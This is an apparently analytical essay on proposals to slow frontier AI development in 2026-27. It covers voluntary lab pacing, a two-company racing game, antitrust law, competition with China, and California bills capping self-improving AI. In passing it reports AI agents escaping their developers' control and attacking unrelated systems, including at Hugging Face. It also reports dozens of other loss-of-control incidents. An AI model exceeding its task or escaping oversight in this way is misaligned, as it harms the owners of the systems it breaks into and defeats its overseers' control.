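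In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), posted three days before Jurkovic's essay, Grace argues that there is a low risk of AI development not restarting for an extremely long time after a stop. She compares this worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she argues, people will not forget about it. She also questions why the present generation should run a huge risk to keep the decision out of its successors' hands.

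Grace is persuasive about "forever", but wolajacy could be right that a one-year pause would cause a slump of five or ten years. A commenter on Grace's earlier post cites nuclear power as a warning, since countries that turned against it have often taken decades to build reactors again. AI is different because companies could keep selling their current models during a pause, which would preserve much of the revenue that attracts investors.

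Grace similarly argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping AI too much, because the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She counts badly designed rules as part of the same small harm, because she thinks they would very often just slow AI down unintentionally.

That last step depends on the rules. Karnofsky feared that a campaign for an early pause would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but still let companies improve algorithms, further train existing models and build more computing hardware. When such a pause ended, companies could use everything they had accumulated at once, and progress might be faster than before. Christiano's proposal avoids part of this problem because it would halt algorithmic progress.

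Enforcing a slowdown also raises concerns about surveillance. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that after Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in November, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection is stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against a pause of a few months. Only a few companies have the computing power to train the most capable models, so inspectors could watch their data centres without watching everyone else. A longer ban would need wider surveillance, because smaller groups might become able to train dangerous models as algorithms improved.

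### Competitors and the best moment to stop

If the leading companies paused alone, those behind them would catch up, which Decker thinks would make AI more dangerous. A company can spend more on monitoring or delay a risky model only if it has a comfortable lead. How long one company or country can pause therefore depends on how far ahead it is, which is why the dispute over China matters so much.

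The size of the lead is also a reason to delay the pause. Suppose the leading companies can stop for only three months without losing their lead. If AI will soon make safety research five times faster, a three-month pause at that point would produce as much safety research as 15 months at the current pace. On this argument, the best time to pause is just before AI becomes too dangerous, when it can help most with the research.

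Grace doubts that anyone could time it so well. She thinks a first pause would make a second more likely, because governments and companies would have developed the means to carry one out and people would have seen that stopping is possible. She also thinks the public largely dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, and that a successful pause would change that sense of powerlessness. Grace suggests that using goodwill on a pause might create more of it, whereas people who want to wait implicitly assume that they have a fixed amount, enough for one pause.

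Commenters on her post cited the Covid-19 lockdowns as a counterexample, since many people resented them enough to make a repeat harder. Others replied that a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people's daily lives. One commenter put the odds that an early pause would help a later one at about 50-50, and worried that a pause which achieved little, or let China catch up, would discredit the idea.

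Public understanding matters here too. Patel's episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The public might support a longer pause after seeing more of what AI can do, but only if the events that convince people leave enough time to act.

Whether a pause in 2027 would be too early depends largely on how accurate Jurkovic's forecast is. If AI is about to take over AI research, there may be little time left for a better-timed pause. But if progress slows by itself, a pause that year will look like a false alarm and make the next one harder to get.

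## Persuading AI companies to slow down without government

Jurkovic puts lab advocacy, or persuading the companies to slow down, first among his recommendations. It is attractive because a chief executive can postpone a training run in an afternoon, while new laws take months even after a disaster. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that Congress needed about eight months after Enron's collapse to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, and calls that one of the fast cases. An agency then typically spends 12 to 24 months writing detailed rules. The commenter estimates four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule. A short law ordering companies to stop would need fewer rules, so the estimate is probably too pessimistic for a pause, but even eight months would use up most of Jurkovic's one-year timeline.

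A company can also abandon a voluntary slowdown as quickly as it adopted one, and outsiders might not find out.

### Who can put pressure on a company

Employees can act fastest. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Employees could make the same threat to delay a training run. It would be credible because few people can do their work and competitors would hire them immediately. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), by October researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a bigger say on safety, and employees of both companies and Google had joined public campaigns on AI policy.

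Employees may lose this leverage once AI does most of the research, because a company could then carry on without the people who quit. If Jurkovic is right that AI will automate much of the work in 2027, employees have about as long to use their leverage as he thinks there is to arrange a slowdown.

Company leaders are the smallest group, and the other groups matter mostly because they influence these leaders. In an undated comment, Jurkovic says there will plausibly be "days or weeks" in which a few people decide whether the main US companies pace AI. He expects people with a concrete proposal for pacing to have immense influence then. If he is right, much of lab advocacy would be preparation, such as drafting terms that several executives could accept and finding people inside each company who would argue for them.

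Leaders also respond to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic's practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

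Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors a false idea of how much it matters. He also considers the standards that Anthropic is spreading woefully inadequate. The mechanism probably works less well for a slowdown than for practices that require smaller sacrifices, since a company that stops training may lose its place in the market, while letting in outside evaluators only takes away a little privacy.

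Customers can cancel a subscription immediately, although businesses with contracts take longer. A boycott mostly moves money from one AI company to another. It could reward a company for slowing down or punish the most reckless one, but it would slow the whole field only if many customers gave up AI altogether. Investors could refuse to pay for new data centres or replace a company's directors, but shareholders usually vote only once a year, and most of them bought their shares hoping for fast growth.

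Public protest works mainly by embarrassing employees or giving customers a reason to leave. Jurkovic advises would-be advocates to talk to the leaders of two existing groups, QuitGPT and Stop the AI Race. He expects serious incidents to bring sudden waves of pressure from inside and outside the companies, which could be extremely productive or counterproductive depending on what people demand. A protest movement can take years to grow, so on a one-year timeline it may achieve the most by having a specific demand ready when an incident happens.

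### What the companies have offered

Employees made the first large public move in July 2026, with the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government for help but did not promise to slow down themselves, saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

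Some of them added personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved, which is close to what Jurkovic recommends. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally".

The chief executives followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

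Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. This is the best evidence that company leaders can move quickly, but they did not agree on how much to slow down. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

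Amodei was blunter in his second essay, published on 30 November. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. But he did want to slow development down, and he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models.

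Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. One commenter on that post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

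The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland gives the medians and warns that the uncertainty is high.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
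| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | Same estimate |

The figures for the longer waiting period are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Each model helps to build the next, so the delays from a waiting period add up. Delaying a single training run has much less effect because researchers keep finding better methods and can use them when the run starts. The group thinks its estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

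In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment. Anthropic's 14-day wait would provide a few weeks, and the waiting period in the law he proposes would provide less than half a year, so most of the slowdown he wants would have to come from the law's other provisions. His decisions show that a leading company can accept a delay without a law requiring it, but they don't show that lab advocacy works, since he presents them as Anthropic's own initiative.

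On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if the companies agree on numerical limits and let outsiders check the safeguards, but Altman and Brockman have not yet set a number. They also assume that superintelligence will exist, while Jurkovic wants a slowdown before it does.

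They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, following Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures. He noted that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, and argued that companies could easily game it and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

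Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also applies to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That speed has recently doubled, so halving it would return it to its earlier level. The effect would be smaller if companies moved money and researchers from pretraining to methods the cap doesn't restrict.

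The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. It opposes relying mainly on "safety cases", structured arguments that a particular system is safe, to pace AI development at present. It thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements about which models are safe. A company under commercial pressure would have an incentive to settle such disputes in its own favour.

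### A worked example with two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down. If they avoid a catastrophe, advanced AI brings them 100 points of benefit in total. If both race or both slow down, each gets 50 points, but if only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its probability is 10% if both slow down and 40% if at least one races. Each company's expected payoff is its points multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

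| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 45, B 45 | A 6, B 54 |
| **A races** | A 54, B 6 | A 30, B 30 |

If B slows down, A gets 54 points by racing and 45 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 6 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 30 points each, although both would have preferred to slow down and get 45 each.

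The companies' beliefs about the danger can change which choice is best for them. If they thought a race carried a 60% risk of catastrophe, racing alone would be worth 36 points, less than the 45 from slowing down together. Each would then want to slow down if the other did, and would mainly need to trust that the other would. With these invented numbers, racing alone stops being the better option at a risk of 50%. Convincing executives that racing is more dangerous than they thought could therefore make an agreement possible even if nothing else about their market changes.

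Suppose the risk is still 40% and A promises to stay slow as long as B does. The promise achieves little by itself, because B can agree, race in secret and collect 54 points. But if A can find out within two weeks and resume racing, B gains only a short head start and ends up with little more than 30 points, compared with 45 for keeping its word. The threat to resume therefore deters cheating only if A can detect it in time.

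A must detect it sooner when the companies are closer together. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so quarterly inspections could come too late. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Jurkovic thinks a US-wide pause is mostly achievable if evaluators get kinds of access that companies have already granted in some cases.

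The threat also weakens as AI progress accelerates. If a two-week head start were enough to build a system nobody could catch up with, cheating would be worthwhile even if A discovered it immediately. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain before AI automates most of the research, which gives companies another reason to start early.

Jurkovic wants companies to practise limited measures and verify them to each other before attempting larger ones. The AI Futures Project sees Anthropic's 14-day wait as valuable for the same reason. If a competitor matched the wait and evaluators confirmed that both companies had complied, they would have some reason to try 30 days. If no competitor matched it, Anthropic would have lost only a couple of weeks.

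*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, the developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause. The shared auditor seems the most promising of the three versions that need no new law, because competitors could check on each other without seeing each other's secrets.

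### Competition law and investors

A pact to slow down could be illegal, because US competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Even a conditional promise made in public carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only competitor to end a price war. Both cases concerned prices, and a court might be more lenient about an agreement to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would probably not want to rely on that.

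Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it plans to challenge an arrangement, which would be faster than passing a law. But this would still involve the government, which Jurkovic's first recommendation is meant to avoid.

Companies would take less legal risk if each adopted the same published limit on its own, as Pachocki proposes. But this arrangement may also be the weakest in practice, because companies that have promised each other nothing can each drop the limit when it becomes inconvenient.

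Going public adds to the pressure on Anthropic not to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. People who buy shares on that basis may sell if it announces a pause, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money for computing power. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh its public purpose against profit. This protects them if they choose to slow down, but the share price could still fall.

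Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead, so the proposal may suit Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei responds to such suspicion by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes hasn't. This mixed record is a good reason to want outside verification, but it doesn't make slowing down a worse idea.

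### China and others outside the agreement

Two companies that perfectly keep an agreement to slow down can do so only until the leading developer outside it catches up. Employees, customers and protesters could pressure an American company that refused to join, but they have little influence over companies in China.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If they stopped and Chinese developers kept going, they would have at most about a year before losing the lead. This window is much longer than the delays Anthropic has accepted so far, so competition with China doesn't rule out a more ambitious slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei considers the lead large enough for reasonable precautions and thinks the US has other ways to restrain China. Amodei's plan includes keeping export controls while seeking cooperation with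 China on safety.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the lead is short, but it thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the US could manage alone without falling behind. It therefore wants the US to pause first and then negotiate with China, and complains that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination in his second essay. If the talks failed and the US had to end its pause, the group would also want the US to try to slow China down.

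Pausing first is a gamble. Chinese developers would gain ground every month, so their government might prolong the talks while they caught up. But China has little reason to believe that the US wants a mutual slowdown while American companies are racing. The US could limit the loss by resuming development, but someone in Washington would have to recognize in time that the talks had failed.

In the AI Futures Project's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, countries coordinate before the US seriously regulates its own companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the project accepts that starting in the US may be better in practice. Companies could start even sooner by pausing voluntarily, perhaps for the several months the lead might last. But they cannot negotiate a treaty with China, so a slowdown of many years would require the government to get involved before the lead ran out.

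## Lobbying California for a law or executive order

Jurkovic's second recommendation is to lobby California for a law that would bind competing companies at the same time and punish those that cheat, or for an executive order with the same effect. A voluntary pact can't do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Many of their researchers live in the state, and its roughly 40 million residents are a large market.

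State rules could also let AI companies slow down together without breaking competition law. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian scheme that limited how many raisins growers could sell, although the growers could not lawfully have agreed to the same limits among themselves. If California ordered AI companies to slow down and supervised the slowdown, the same reasoning would probably protect them.

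Few people work on this. Moses reports Jurkovic's figure of about 15 full-time workers on AI safety legislation in California, so one more person would enlarge the group by about 7%. The exact number depends on who counts, since legislative staff, state officials and general technology campaigners all do some of this work. When Moses looked for organisations that focus on catastrophic risk and have people shaping Californian policy, he could name only Encode AI and Fathom, and he asked readers to tell him of others. He had missed at least one, the Secure AI Project, which three weeks later was co-sponsoring two major bills. (In California a bill's sponsor is an outside group or official that champions it. The legislator who introduces it is its author.)

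### California's existing AI safety laws

California's main law on advanced AI is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies withhold their risk assessments of internally used models from the public. Companies now send summaries of those assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which has to keep them confidential. Under the law, the public learns least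 about AI that does research inside a company, which is the use that most worries Jurkovic.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors, describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence. The law was not meant to slow anyone down. Acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, so the law first makes companies disclose what they know. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still has to respond to recursive self-improvement. Starting with disclosure is sensible if the state has several years, but under Jurkovic's forecast it may not have time for the later steps.

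Newsom signed two more laws in 2026, both about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework run by the Government Operations Agency and says it takes effect on 1 January. Moses adds that the criteria for approving auditors are due on 1 May 2027. A company that passes an audit can cite it in court if someone sues over harm from its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and follow rules on independence and reporting. The two legislators had announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that they would amend their bills to work together.

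Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company could comply with all of them and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. Moses writes that the order directed state agencies to implement the audit laws sooner and to recommend policy on four other subjects: mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches (ways to shut a model down quickly) and broader incident reporting. The agencies had until 16 November.

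Their recommendations reached the governor's office on 18 November, according to the LessWrong post *We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026). They included shutting down dangerous models, embedding auditors, strengthening companies' safety plans and capping recursive self-improvement. The cap was not among the subjects Moses lists from the order. Its inclusion is encouraging for Jurkovic's plan, because within a week of his essay state officials had proposed a limit on the process he fears.

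The order gave instructions to state agencies, which work for the governor, but it did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything. A governor normally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies.

Emergency powers are the main exception. California's governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people's safety is in extreme peril, and Newsom used this authority in March 2020 to order residents to stay at home. A governor could try to order a halt to AI training in the same way. But people were already dying of Covid-19 in California when Newsom issued his order, and courts would probably be more sceptical of an emergency based on a forecast. The power is therefore most useful after a serious incident. Lobbyists could prepare for such an incident by drafting an order that the governor's lawyers are willing to defend.

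### The calendar and the new governor

A California bill usually takes effect on the 1 January after it passes. A bill that passes in 2027 would therefore take effect on 1 January 2028, seven weeks after Jurkovic's 12 months end and about when he expects AGI. Moses lists four faster routes, shown in the table alongside the ordinary one.

| Route | Who has to agree | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|
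| Ordinary bill | A majority of each house, and the governor | 1 January 2028 |
| Bill with an urgency clause | Two-thirds of each house, and the governor | When the governor signs it |
| Bill attached to the state budget | A majority of each house, and the governor | When the governor signs it, often in June or July |
| Executive order | The governor | At once, but mainly for state agencies |
| Emergency powers | The governor | At once, if the courts allow it |

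A two-thirds vote requires 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. Democrats won 60 and 30 of those seats in 2024. A party with that many seats could pass an urgency bill alone if it lost no more than six votes in the Assembly and three in the Senate. The state constitution also forbids urgency bills from changing the duties of any office, and opponents might try to use this rule against a bill that gives an official new powers over AI.

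An urgency clause removes the wait after a bill passes, but it doesn't shorten the months before. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it at the end of September. A bill with an urgency clause that followed the same schedule in 2027 would take effect with six or seven weeks of Jurkovic's window left.

The budget route looks better. Legislators must pass a budget by 15 June, and the bills that carry it out need only a simple majority and take effect immediately. Each of these bills must include some spending connected to the budget, which should be easy for a programme that needs inspectors. A limit on AI research could apply from the summer of 2027. But legislative leaders and the governor largely negotiate these bills among themselves, so a lobbyist would have to persuade those few people in the first half of the year.

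Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor on 4 January 2027, less than seven weeks after the recommendations arrived. Newsom could still issue another order before he leaves, but any bill from the new session will go to Becerra.

In 2024 both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down promptly, test them for safety and undergo an annual outside audit. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he is leaving, which may give a similar bill a better chance. Moses wants lawmakers to try again as soon as Becerra takes office. However, Becerra has never had to sign or veto an AI bill, and AI companies will be lobbying him too.

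Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, asked in a comment on Moses's survey why Newsom had changed course. SB 53 looked to him like a watered-down SB 1047, and he wondered whether Newsom could accept it because he had already defended innovation once, or because the politics had shifted. The answer would be useful to lobbyists, because if a governor needs to reject one strong bill before signing a weaker one, the process takes two years.

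### The bills of 7 December

The 2027–28 session opened on 7 December 2026 with several bills on advanced AI, and the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would place a moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans.

The proposal with the most published detail is Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors are Encode, the Secure AI Project and Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives its main provisions:

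- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they give to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them.
- Companies could devote only a limited share of their computing power to AI that builds more capable AI.
- They would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every three months.

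Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, which he did not name. He was still working out what the independent evaluation would cost.

Focal News reports in *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) that the same office could also intervene if AI advanced at a pace that might threaten security or the developers' control of their systems. It could limit research on the most advanced models, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require companies to devote a share of their computing power to reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

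It is not entirely clear from press accounts how much would happen automatically. If the cap and the waiting period apply from the day the law takes effect, companies have to slow down unless the state relaxes the limits. But companies need not slow down while officials gather evidence and lawyers dispute it if every limit depends on findings. METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to reach even a rough estimate, and a state office dealing with a hostile company could take longer. Keeping the automatic limits in the bill is therefore important for supporters who want a slowdown in 2027.

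In other respects Becker's bill is close to what people in the field have asked for. It limits computing power for AI research, which is the AI Futures Project's preferred method. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these limits "speed limits". The bill's waiting period resembles the one Amodei wants in a law. When the AI Futures Project estimated what such a wait would gain, it assumed a start in January 2027, so a Californian waiting period that began in July would gain less.

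McNerney has introduced two bills. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The other would require continuous human oversight of AI development by the outside evaluators that his earlier law created.

The effect of the pause depends on how it defines self-improvement. A narrow definition, covering only AI that trains its own successor without people, would forbid something no company has yet achieved, and research would continue at full speed until one came close. A broad definition, covering any use of AI in building better AI, would disrupt most of the work at the leading companies, whose engineers now rely on AI to write code. Legislators will be tempted to settle for the narrow definition because it might pass easily, while the broad one would meet fierce resistance. The narrow version would still have some value if inspectors could tell when a company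 was about to build an AI that could train its successor without people.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, is about AI safety standards and enforcement. Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsor this bill too, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

All these proposals need competent outside evaluators, and California has barely begun to approve any. The criteria for approval are not due until May, and organisations will then have to apply, hire staff and gain access to the companies. The Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, would also need people who can tell whether a company has labelled its computing power honestly. One of the Carnegie report's co-authors has already joined the office, and another has joined Anthropic.

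### The bills' prospects

The legislature is clearly willing to take up AI bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists measures from 2026 that affect employers, advertisers, large online platforms, healthcare providers and lawyers, including the first ban in any US state on firing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated system's output. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a comprehensive set of safeguards. Moses expects some version of a kill-switch law to pass without extra help, and therefore gives it only medium priority.

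Still, protecting workers from software is a more familiar task than telling five of the state's most valuable companies how to do research. The history of SB 53 suggests that a strong bill will be weakened before it passes. If companies won even a small concession, such as a later start date, an exemption for existing projects or a long appeals process, the law might do nothing to slow research before 2028.

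Attorney General Bonta's support is an advantage. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests of experimental models, which escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. The suit gives legislators a reason to act, and Bonta says he supports Becker's bill as a way to address the underlying problems. The suit might also lead to new restrictions by itself, since companies sometimes accept them to settle a case, but a large lawsuit can last longer than a year.

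### Whether safety rules would slow training

Moses gives high priority to mandatory access for independent evaluators and to safety standards that a model must meet before a company releases it or trains a more powerful one. He thinks a well-written law on standards could win the companies' support.

Arnold is not very interested in such standards. He expects the next few AI systems to be safe enough to pass them, and thinks the aim should be to slow training and delay AI progress from taking off. He would welcome safety requirements if they slowed training significantly, but he expects them to act "more like a speedbump".

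Arnold is right about rules that only govern release, since they don't restrict a company's internal research. The companies' possible support for a standard is also a reason to ask how much it would burden them. But he wrote his comment before Becker and McNerney introduced their bills, which do target internal research. His objection is a good reason for lobbyists to choose carefully among the California bills and to spend less effort on one that would pass anyway or change little.

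### Federal lawsuits and pre-emption

The federal government may try to stop California. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Becker called the order a dangerous power grab in *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). Moses reports that California's laws are among the targets of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force.

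A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override one, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do so. Until Congress acts, the federal government has to persuade a court to block a state law, for example by arguing that the state is interfering with trade between states.

In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The ruling suggests that the state can set conditions on AI products sold to Californians. A limit on how a company uses computers in a Texan data centre is harder to defend, because California would be regulating research rather than a product sold in the state. The limit would be easier to defend if it applied to researchers who direct the work from San Francisco.

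Even if California eventually won in court, a judge could suspend the law while the case continued, and a six-month suspension would use up most of the period for which Jurkovic wants it. Legislators could limit the damage by writing the bill so that each part can stand if a court blocks another. If a court blocked the cap on computing power, for example, the monthly reports might still take effect and give the other companies or the federal government better information.

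### Companies leaving the state

In an undated comment, Jurkovic considers how AI companies might respond if California pursued an aggressive pause against their will. They could move their headquarters, move their employees or refuse to offer their models to Californians. He thinks all of these options would hurt them badly. If employees suddenly could not do AI research in California, he writes, a company would probably lose months of progress and many of its staff. Withdrawing from the state would plausibly be a public relations disaster and would cut off a substantial share of its customers.

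This reply works best against the worry that everyone would suddenly leave California. A company can move only its headquarters at little cost. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021 and kept many engineers in California, so a law that applied only to companies headquartered in California would be easy to avoid. The law would have to cover research that people do in the state or models that companies sell there.

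A company could also leave gradually. While legislators spend months debating these bills, it could open offices in Seattle or Austin and ask its most important researchers to go first. Google already has a large AI research centre in London. The loss from a gradual move would be smaller than Jurkovic suggests, though researchers who dislike moving to avoid a safety law could still resign.

Moving also gets easier as AI takes over research. A company that depends mainly on AI agents can run them from any data centre and keep a small staff wherever the law is most lenient, instead of having to persuade a thousand people to leave San Francisco. Jurkovic expects this change during 2027, so the state may have the most influence over the companies at the start of that year, before any of the new bills could take effect.

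Even so, a delay of a few months would help someone whose deadline is a year away. The greater danger is that legislators who believe companies will leave may weaken the bill to keep jobs and tax revenue. A company can get that result by threatening to move, without paying for an actual move.

### The estimate of 23,552 phone calls

Ben AI Safety's post suggests that ordinary residents help by calling state legislators. It says the November recommendations will probably become law if supporters make 23,552 calls by 1 May 2027, and it treats that month as the earliest reasonable date for superintelligence. The target starts at 50 calls by 1 December and rises to 818 by 1 February, with more than half of the calls planned for April.

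Ben AI Safety got the figure by applying a model in Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates from uncertain quantities, to a state of about 40 million people. The figure works out to one call for every 1,700 residents, or about 196 for each of the 120 legislators.

Nobody can know such a number to five digits. Estimating how calls affect votes requires knowing how often a campaign changes a legislator's mind, which is hard to learn from past campaigns. People make more calls about bills that are already popular, so a bill's success after many calls does not prove that the calls caused it. The effect also depends on who is calling. Two hundred constituents who each explain their own reasons may worry a legislator from a marginal seat, while two hundred reading from one script may only be counted in a weekly tally. If the companies' supporters organised their own calls, the target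 would rise.

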